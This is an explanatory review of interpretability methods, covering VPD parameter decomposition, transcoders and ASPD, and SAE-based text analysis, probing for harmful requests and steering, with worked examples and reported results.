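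The first result shows that APD can separate mechanisms that share two dimensions. It doesn't test whether APD can ignore unused structure, because this network's weights process the same features that make up its data. The second toy network may become a harder test. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reverse-engineers a version of it and describes a plan to use the result as a known answer for checking APD and its successor.

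APD is impractical for large networks because every component has as many numbers as the whole network. It is also sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more scalable method, SPD, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A rank-one matrix is the product of two vectors, so a subcomponent of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a trained network that predicts which subcomponents the input requires, and it tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the others.

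SPD worked on toy models, but Bushnaq and colleagues found several problems when they tried it on language models. In particular, random removals could look harmless even when carefully chosen ones did a lot of damage. VPD adds a search for these harmful removals.

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ u vᵀ + Δ

where each pair of vectors u and v forms one subcomponent. For an input activation x, a subcomponent measures how far x lies along v and adds that multiple of u to the output. So v is its read direction and u is its write direction. If v = (1, 1), u = (2, 0) and x = (3, 4), the subcomponent adds 7 × (2, 0) = (14, 0). Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to cover, and a penalty on its size keeps it small. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

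A second network, the causal importance function, gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token position. An importance of 1 means the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. Δ always has an importance of 0.

VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is between 0 and 1, so m can be anywhere from g to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0.4 and r is 0.5, its strength is 0.7. If g is 0, it can have any strength, including zero. The model runs with these masked weights, and training reduces the KL divergence between its predictions and the original ones.

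In half of this reconstruction loss, the values of r are random. In the other half, an optimiser chooses them to make the predictions as bad as possible. It starts from the values it found in earlier training steps and updates them three times per step, which takes less compute than starting a new search at every step.

Two further penalties keep the description short. The minimality penalty sums gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions. The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which raises the penalty for an importance of 0.1 from 0.01 to about 0.40. By the end, VPD can lower this penalty a lot by reducing small importances to exactly zero.

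The frequency penalty discourages subcomponents that do several jobs. If s is a subcomponent's total gᵖ over a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to

s × log₂(1 + s)

Suppose one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs, each at eight positions. It has s = 16 and a penalty of about 65. Splitting it into two subcomponents, each with s = 8, lowers the total penalty to about 51. The minimality penalty is 16 in both cases, so it does not favour separating the jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues give an information-theoretic motivation for this formula but say they arrived at it largely by experiment.

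### Why every combination must be removable

VPD requires that removing any combination of unneeded subcomponents leave the output intact. Testing only the removal of all of them at once would be easier.

Suppose the correct output is 2, and three subcomponents contribute 2, 5 and −5. Removing the last two together leaves the output at 2, so the first alone would pass the easier check. But removing only the 5 gives −3, and removing only the −5 gives 7. All three subcomponents affect the output, even though two of them cancel, so VPD's rule counts all three as needed on this input.

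Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example of what the easier check would allow. For each training text, one could invent a component that reproduces the model's output on that text when used alone, and mark it as needed only for that text. One extra component could make all the components sum to the original weights. This decomposition would pass the easier check perfectly, although it is just a list of texts and outputs. It would fail VPD's check, because switching on other texts' components would ruin the output.

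The same rule prevents VPD from dividing up a simple layer the way a transcoder can. Suppose a layer copies two numbers unchanged, and the decomposition has four subcomponents that each copy the part of the input along one direction, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The 0-degree subcomponent alone copies the input (1, 0) correctly, but if a mask also switches on the 45-degree one, that adds (0.5, 0.5) and the output becomes (1.5, 0.5). Together at full strength, the four subcomponents would also double every input, so they don't add up to the layer's weights.

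*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tested a case like this by inserting a copying layer into the five-feature toy network. SPD found seven subcomponents of non-negligible size, the number expected from five features and a layer that copies two dimensions.

Random masks can miss errors that a deliberate search finds. Suppose there are 100 pairs of subcomponents thought to be unneeded, and in each pair one adds 0.5 to the output and the other subtracts 0.5. With independent random masks, most of the errors cancel, and the output is typically off by about 2. An optimiser that keeps every positive contribution and removes every negative one changes the output by 50.

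### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the same four-layer, 67-million-parameter model they used to test transcoders. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, but not the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and final activations into scores. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, about 10,000 were live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At each position, an average of 205 had an importance above zero. Describing these 205 takes fewer than 800,000 numbers, under 3% of the number of decomposed weights.

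The table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks, all without Δ. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Subcomponents used | Cross-entropy loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
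| Only those with g above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| All multiplied by g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with g above 0.5, at full strength | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents add up almost exactly to the original model. But if the importances were completely right, applying random masks or keeping only the needed subcomponents would also give a loss of 2.72. Keeping only the roughly 205 subcomponents that VPD marks as needed raises the loss by more than 0.2, so the others must together contribute something.

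Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward blocks at once. At the same level of sparsity, VPD damaged the model less than transcoders trained in the ordinary way, to reproduce each block's output. This was true whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per block or the total number of active parameters.

The advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the model's predictions, as they had trained VPD. The best of these transcoders beat VPD in the settings they were trained for but did much worse in others, while VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 across all three settings. The researchers expect VPD to have a higher loss in the transcoders' own settings because it doesn't learn to compensate for a particular pattern of errors.

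VPD's consistency is good evidence that it avoids this kind of compensation, but the comparison somewhat favours VPD. It trains with masks on random subsets of the matrices, so its training covers conditions much like those in all three tests, whereas each transcoder's training covered only one.

The subcomponents were also fairly easy to interpret. An intruder test gives a language model several texts on which a subcomponent is active and one on which it isn't, and the model has to find the odd one out. When the researchers counted only importances above 0.1, VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than those trained end to end. It did much worse when they included smaller importances.

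### Feature splitting and random seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues tested for feature splitting by training VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed roughly constant, so extra capacity doesn't lead VPD to keep producing narrower units. The number of live transcoder latents, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

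A second comparison is less convincing. The researchers looked for units in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a larger one, counting a match when the output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. They found more than one match for 57% of the latents when comparing a transcoder with 4,000 latents per layer to one with 32,000, but for only 2.7% of the subcomponents when comparing the smallest VPD run to the largest. However, VPD's subcomponents generally had low similarity across these runs, and a subcomponent with no match also counts as not having split.

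Runs with different random seeds show the same lack of agreement. The average similarity between a subcomponent's direction and the closest one in another run was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions. Both are well above the 0.13 for untrained subcomponents, but only slightly above the earlier figure for transcoders trained end to end, and far below the one for ordinary transcoders.

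Bushnaq and colleagues consider it possible that the network has many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a run of VPD could still describe the computation correctly, much as two different sets of axes can describe the same space, but its roughly 10,000 subcomponents couldn't be the unique units that the network uses.

### Attention, a circuit and a hand edit

VPD also works on attention blocks, which researchers have found hard to decompose with dictionaries. Each head in an attention block determines how much to attend to each earlier token by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. In the second layer of the 67-million-parameter model, one head attends mostly to the previous token, and several others do so to a lesser extent. VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together produce this behaviour across the heads. Removing their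 interaction eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been strong or moderate.

The researchers then studied how the model continues "The princess lost", where it gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They trained new importances to find which subcomponents matter for this one prediction, once with adversarial masks and once with only the importances as masks.

| Training of the new importances | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with importances as masks | Probability with adversarial masks |
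|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Without adversarial masks | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two understandable pathways. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the next position through the last layer's attention block. The other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing a single attention subcomponent of the first pathway from the full model changes the model's most likely next word to "his".

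These six subcomponents predict "her" more confidently than the model itself, but they don't fully explain its prediction. The model has other pathways that favour different words, and nothing in the six suppresses them. When adversarial masks switch the other subcomponents on again, the prediction collapses. The larger set of 150 withstands these masks much better, but the researchers didn't try to explain all of it. They suspect the same problem affects much of the research that identifies circuits by masking parts of a network without an adversarial test.

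In another experiment, they edited the weights by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They chose a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons but not on the same character elsewhere, and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score for "o". The edit worked, with some side effects.

They compared the hand edit with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable changes to the same matrix. An adapter trained on 947 examples avoided side effects better than the hand edit, both near emoticons and in other text. One trained on 10 examples did better only near emoticons. The researchers say they deliberately chose a task for which the model had a few specialised subcomponents.

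The edit shows that the subcomponent's read direction picks out emoticons well enough to use. It is weaker evidence of what the model normally does with that information, because the researchers replaced the write direction. An equally precise emoticon detector found by another method might have worked as well.

### Harmful combinations that remain

VPD's central claim is that the model doesn't need the subcomponents with zero importance. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging masks on 128 texts, running it for more steps than in training.

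| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Assigning equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would give a KL divergence of at most 10.8, so the last two results are much worse than random guessing. The optimiser produced them without removing any subcomponent with an importance of 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that perfect robustness would be too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits add small errors that normally cancel, as in the example with 100 pairs. An optimiser could keep all the errors that point one way and remove the rest, which would damage the output even if the network doesn't use those circuits in any ordinary sense. Counting all those circuits as needed would make the description much longer just to cover extremely rare combinations.

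This is a reasonable objection to an unlimited search, but the researchers had already made the optimiser use the same setting for each subcomponent across all 128 texts. They did this so that it would find systematic faults instead of accidents on single texts. They accept that much greater robustness is probably possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness by the combinations that people will use. Someone erasing a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would remove the subcomponents that matter only in texts about biology. This removal should leave the model's behaviour on other texts unchanged, but the decomposition wouldn't have to withstand the worst removal that an optimiser could find. The suggestion is sensible for a planned edit, but it gives less support to the broader hope of combining explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model. They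 say they don't know how much robustness that would take.

Part of the test may also be stricter than necessary. If one mechanism consists of two rank-one subcomponents, VPD masks them separately, although someone studying the network would only want to remove them together. The researchers have a method for grouping subcomponents, but they apply it after training.

### The network that predicts importance

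The causal importance function is much larger than the model it helps explain. It is a transformer with eight layers. Its residual stream is 2,048 numbers wide, and the hidden layers of its feed-forward blocks are 8,192 wide. The published settings are enough to calculate its size:

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 27,648 × 2,048 | 57 million |
| Eight layers | 8 × (4 × 2,048² + 2 × 2,048 × 8,192) | 403 million |
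| Output | 2,048 × 38,912 | 80 million |
| Total | | 539 million |

That is about eight times the size of the whole language model and 19 times the number of weights that VPD decomposed. The function also uses activations from every layer and position, including those for later words that aren't available to the language model when it makes a prediction.

The function only chooses how much of each subcomponent to keep, so it can't add anything to the output directly, but its choices can still help produce the right output. Bushnaq and colleagues report that they could easily get almost perfect predictions with the importances as masks if they trained for that, but that this wouldn't show that VPD had captured more of the model's computation. Random and adversarial masks limit this problem by switching unneeded subcomponents back on. The worse the decomposition performs under adversarial masks,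 the less certain it is that the importances reflect what the model uses.

The description of 205 subcomponents per position also leaves out the computation needed to find them. This is acceptable if the function is only a fast way to estimate the results of ablations, which researchers could in principle check directly. The omission would be more serious if nobody could tell which subcomponents a new text needs without running a large network they don't understand. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss how to make the function more accurate, and expect larger models to need larger functions.

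### The data still affect the pieces

VPD learns its subcomponents and their importances from text, in this case the Pile. The weights alone often can't determine the pieces. For example, a layer that copies two numbers, x and y, has the weights

(1, 0)
(0, 1)

One decomposition has a subcomponent that copies x and a second that copies y. Another has a subcomponent for the direction (1, 1) and a second for (1, −1). Both add up exactly to the same weights.

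The first decomposition needs only one subcomponent per input if every input has either x or y equal to zero, and the second does if every input has x = y or x = −y. VPD's penalties would therefore favour different subcomponents for the same layer depending on the data, even if later layers treated all directions alike. Although a pattern in the data can't add a circle to the weights, it can still affect how VPD divides them.

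VPD can also miss mechanisms behind rare behaviour. If the training text never triggers a mechanism, nothing in training leads VPD to separate it from the rest of the weights or give it any importance. The mechanism is still somewhere in the total, but nobody would find it by looking at the live subcomponents.

Even the right subcomponents wouldn't fully explain the network. Features of the model, as defined earlier, make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. VPD looks for a small number of simple subcomponents on each input, but it doesn't penalise complicated connections between them. Bushnaq and colleagues call its objective a proxy for a short description of the computation, and say they lack a good general measure of how simple a subcomponent is. Their diagrams of the princess example show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on that text, but the diagrams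 alone aren't enough to calculate the model's output. An early analysis suggests that subcomponents interact in fairly simple ways inside feed-forward blocks, which would make a fuller explanation easier.

### Larger models and an outside test

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that parameter decomposition has reached networks of about 100 million parameters. Those networks are one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models for which researchers have published dictionaries.

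In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried VPD on larger models, decomposing one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. They argue that weights alone allow too many decompositions, and that VPD's training signal is too indirect in deep models because it comes only from the final output.

In their own method, ASPD, the latents have to reconstruct an activation in the residual stream, as in an SAE, and each latent also switches a rank-one piece of the weight matrix on or off. The active pieces together have to reproduce the matrix's output. The researchers also tested a transcoder adapted to the same format and a version of VPD with an added loss for the matrix's output.

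The table gives scores on an intruder test, where chance is 0.2, and on a weight-editing test. The editing test removes the pieces with the largest estimated effect on one latent of a separate SAE and measures how much that latent changes compared with the others. The score is this measurement divided by the result of removing random pieces, so 1 means no better than random.

| Method | GPT-2, intruder | Gemma, intruder | Qwen, intruder | GPT-2, editing | Gemma, editing | Qwen, editing |
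|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| VPD with added loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Adapted transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, the interpretability of VPD's pieces was about at chance level, even when counting only importances above 0.1. Adding the loss on the matrix's output helped only a little, so the indirect training signal probably isn't the whole problem.

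These results show that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models, but they don't rule out that it could work on them. Cao and colleagues used the same VPD loss coefficients on all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the coefficient for minimality often needs careful tuning. Cao and colleagues also used smaller importance networks than Bushnaq and colleagues did. They used 24,576 subcomponents for the GPT-2 matrix, while Bushnaq and colleagues used 3,072 for a matrix of the same shape and recommend at most about twice as many as necessary.

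The editing test also favours methods that follow the activations, because its targets are SAE latents. If an SAE has divided a circle into arcs that the network doesn't use as separate units, a faithful decomposition of the weights shouldn't be able to change one arc without changing the others.

ASPD gives up much of the appeal of decomposing weights. Its final version doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original matrix, and it doesn't test whether the inactive pieces can be removed in any combination. Like an SAE, it can also assign latents to structure that the network doesn't use.

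But ASPD has produced some evidence about the network's own computation. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the known circuit that completes sentences such as "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. In one attention head that helps the model avoid repeating a name, they found a query piece and a key piece that contribute strongly to the head's attention pattern. Removing both from the weights largely suppressed that pattern.

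## When the difference matters for a practical purpose

Some uses of a dictionary don't depend on which features the network uses. People who study a collection of text want to find patterns in the data, so features of the activations may be what they need. A system that detects harmful requests needs a signal that tracks harm reliably, whether or not later layers use it. But to change a model's behaviour or explain what causes it, researchers need to find features that the network relies on.

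### Studying text

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE to label text. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document, and an SAE with 65,536 latents breaks up its activations at layer 50. Each latent's highest activation anywhere in the document becomes one entry in a vector, and most entries have a short description, such as "mentions of dogs". The document can come from any person or model, because the aim is to learn about the text rather than about Llama.

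To compare two collections, they calculate how often each latent fires in each one. If a latent fires in 60% of one model's answers and 15% of another's, the difference is 45 percentage points.

Researchers can search documents with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by selecting latents whose descriptions match a query and ranking the documents by how strongly those latents activate. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the SAE search returned a text that kept repeating itself, while ordinary text embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, returned a text about loops.

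Discarding unrelated SAE latents makes it possible to group documents by one aspect. With only the latents about styles of reasoning, solutions to school maths problems fell into groups such as those that use "First" and "Then", while ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time. The SAE's groups weren't always clearer, however. A language model that saw only the groups' descriptions put 55–75% of the solutions back in the right SAE group, compared with 42–98% for ordinary embeddings.

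In one comparison, the researchers gave 1,000 chat prompts to Grok-4 and nine other leading models of the time to find how Grok-4's answers differed. A language model turned the latents that differed most into at most ten hypotheses, and a language model then checked every answer for each hypothesised property. Grok-4 explicitly asked for more context or details 45.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the next highest.

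For two baselines, a language model read all the answers to each prompt together and listed what was unique to Grok-4. In one, the language model then summarised these lists, and in the other, the researchers grouped similar entries automatically.

| Method | Largest confirmed difference for Grok-4 | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 46.3 points | 3.5 million |
| Language model with summaries | 17.7 points | 25.3 million |
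| Language model with grouping | 46.1 points | 27.5 million |

The largest difference that both the SAE and the grouping baseline found was that Grok-4 tends to end by offering further help. The SAE's main advantage over that baseline was therefore that it used fewer tokens. The token counts include the same analysis for two other models, for which the SAE could reuse its labels while the baselines had to process the answers again. With only two models to compare, the SAE still used about half as many tokens.

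On film descriptions from known genres, though, asking GPT-5 directly for the main difference worked better than using the SAE. GPT-5 scored 0.90 and the SAE scored 0.75, where 1 means the answer matches the genre.

These results would be just as valid if Llama used none of the latents, because the researchers check each hypothesis against the text. But the search can't find a pattern that has no latent, and it worked best on text similar to the SAE's training data. An earlier account of the work, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, also reports that grouping texts this way failed to recover known categories of sentiment or emotion, as did grouping them with ordinary embeddings.

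A pattern in the data can also lead to a discovery about a model, but this takes a further test. Jiang and Sun's team looked at 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, a chat model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Latents for maths and lists in the prompts tended to occur together with latents for hope in the responses. Many responses to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model given the same data for comparison did not find this pattern. The researchers then gave Tulu 3 new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase, which it used mostly for problems with several parts and a character, including some coding problems.

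### Detecting a property

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would make the probes used for monitoring more reliable. A probe that relies on a few meaningful latents should be less likely than an ordinary probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with Gemma 2 9B on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They also trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the raw activations.

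The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the other methods. They used validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and measured its score on separate test data. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

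How often the SAE probes won depended heavily on the choice of baseline. When both used only the last token of each text, the SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text while the baselines still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs and found no statistically significant improvement in probing with the newer designs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

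At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar results in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safety training). They then tested the probes on datasets with different jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 even on these unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could separate the training prompts properly. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

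Part of the reason is that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information, which mattered mainly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. When the researchers trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations, the score fell by 0.048 on those prompts but by only 0.0018 on familiar ones.

The linear probe succeeded although nobody had shown that Gemma uses the direction the probe reads. The task required only a readable signal, and the SAE wasn't the best way to find one. The team made SAE research a lower priority because of these and other negative results, although it still considers SAEs useful for exploring unexpected behaviour.

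### Signals that fail when conditions change

Some signals work only because of how the dataset was assembled. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts were more likely than the human ones to end with a full stop.

In an early version of their data, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. A detector based on this latent would miss a harmful question. They corrected the data before comparing the probes, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that researchers can also find such flaws by reading the text that most strongly activates an ordinary probe.

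Even a latent that matches the right concept may cover only part of it. A latent for "living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 at recognising English sentences that contained the phrase. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase. Gemma may well use this latent when it reads English, so a signal can fail on new inputs even if the network uses it.

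A detector that reads a signal later layers ignore can fail in another way. In the toy network described earlier, the three hidden numbers for an input x are x, 0 and x, and the output depends on the third but not the first. Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever the first number is above 4. It works perfectly as long as the first and third numbers are equal. But if further training changes the network so that an input gives 1, 0 and 5, the output is 5 and the detector raises no alarm.

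Nothing in the network's training keeps the two numbers equal, because changing the first has no effect on the loss. A detector that read the third number would still work. Checking whether the model uses the signal is therefore worthwhile when a monitor has to keep working through further training. The check doesn't remove all the risk, because the model could still come to produce the same behaviour in another way.

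### Changing and explaining behaviour

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tests how well SAEs can control a model on a well-understood task, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The circuit for this task depends on the right name, the name that appears twice, and which of the two names comes first.

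The researchers used these three facts to build a supervised dictionary, which describes each activation a as

a ≈ average + u(right name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

Each vector u is the average activation for sentences with a given name or order, minus the average for all sentences. To change the right name from Mary to Anna, the researchers subtract Mary's vector and add Anna's.

They compared this dictionary with SAEs trained on activations from the same kind of sentence and with SAEs trained on general web text. To test whether each dictionary captured the information needed for the task, they replaced the circuit's activations with reconstructions and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name. They also replaced the activations with only the reconstruction error.

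In the editing test, the researchers removed one latent from an activation and added another. They then checked whether the model predicted the same next word as it would with an activation from a sentence that really contained the change. An edit could pass this test by overwriting everything. For example, a dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, could make any change by swapping one latent, without having separated the names from the order. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

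ReLU SAEs trained on the task did well on the reconstruction tests but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. TopK SAEs trained on the task came close to the supervised dictionary, especially when an algorithm chose the best latents for each edit. ReLU SAEs trained on general text did worst on both kinds of test. SAEs with frozen random directions were much worse at editing than trained ones, so the editing test measured something the SAEs had learned.

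Reconstruction alone can therefore produce latents that give precise control, but the conditions here were favourable. All the sentences followed a few templates, so they differed in little except the names and their order, which the circuit uses. General text varies in many more ways, and an SAE has to use latents for those as well. Makelov and colleagues' results for general text are also for the ReLU design, so newer designs might do better.

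Steering asks less of a latent, because the model only has to respond to a push. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) scores steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the intended concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and is fluent (f). It then combines the three scores as

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Arad and colleagues later raised the SAE scores considerably by choosing latents with high output scores.

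Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the scores by changing how they chose and labelled the latents. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that fire often in posts with a particular tag and rarely in other posts, and removed those with low output scores. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas *AxBench* used one setting for all of them. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, latents for tags from several forums did about as well as the benchmark's LoRA baseline, though prompting still did better.

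When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score, performance fell only modestly. The rest of their method selects latents only by which texts activate them, so the small drop means that latents matching a topic in the data could usually also make the model write about it. They found this surprising. One likely reason is that knowing a text's topic helps a language model predict the next words.

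This is encouraging for steering, but a latent that can make a model write about baseball may not be the reason the model mentioned baseball in another text. To explain that mention, researchers would still have to ablate the latent on that text.

### How much of the data's structure a network uses

There is a general argument that features of the activations and features of the model should often be similar. A language model's cross-entropy loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each token comes next in each context. The model can reach this minimum only if its output reflects every pattern in the text that affects what comes next. A model that predicts well must therefore have learned much of the structure of its data and must use that structure to make its predictions.

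This is a good reason to expect common and predictive patterns, such as a text's topic or language, to be both visible in the activations and used by the model. The steering results fit this, as does Picozzi's finding that the strength of an active latent is a good guide to its effect on the output. The argument supports using SAEs to suggest hypotheses about a model or find candidates for steering, but it doesn't show that the latents are the model's own units. A model whose predictions depend on both colour and shape could represent them separately or as coloured shapes, with the same loss either way.

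A real network has limited capacity and can't learn every useful pattern. Suppose one pattern occurs at 1% of positions, and using it raises the probability of the right token from 50% to 55%. This lowers the average loss by 0.01 × log(0.55/0.50), or about 0.00095. Another pattern occurs at one position in ten million, and using it raises the probability from 10% to 90%. This lowers the average loss by about 0.00000022, over 4,000 times less. If both take up the same capacity, a small network is likely to learn the first and not the second. The second may still be present in the activations, since even a random network preserves much of the structure of its input.

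Limited capacity therefore matters most for rare behaviour, which may be what a safety researcher is looking for. An SAE may have a latent for a rare concept that the model ignores, or lack one for a concept that the model uses. For example, the SAE trained on general text lacked a good latent for refusal. This is a reason to test the model directly before explaining a rare behaviour, editing it or concluding that the model isn't capable of it. These mismatches don't matter to someone who only wants to describe a collection of text.

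Whatever the purpose, researchers need data to interpret a network's parts, because they can't understand the weights without connecting them to inputs. For example, they could recognise the VPD subcomponent that detects emoticons only because they could look at the text on which it was active. But researchers can find such parts from the weights or from interventions before interpreting them, so the need for data doesn't show that patterns in the data are enough to identify the parts.
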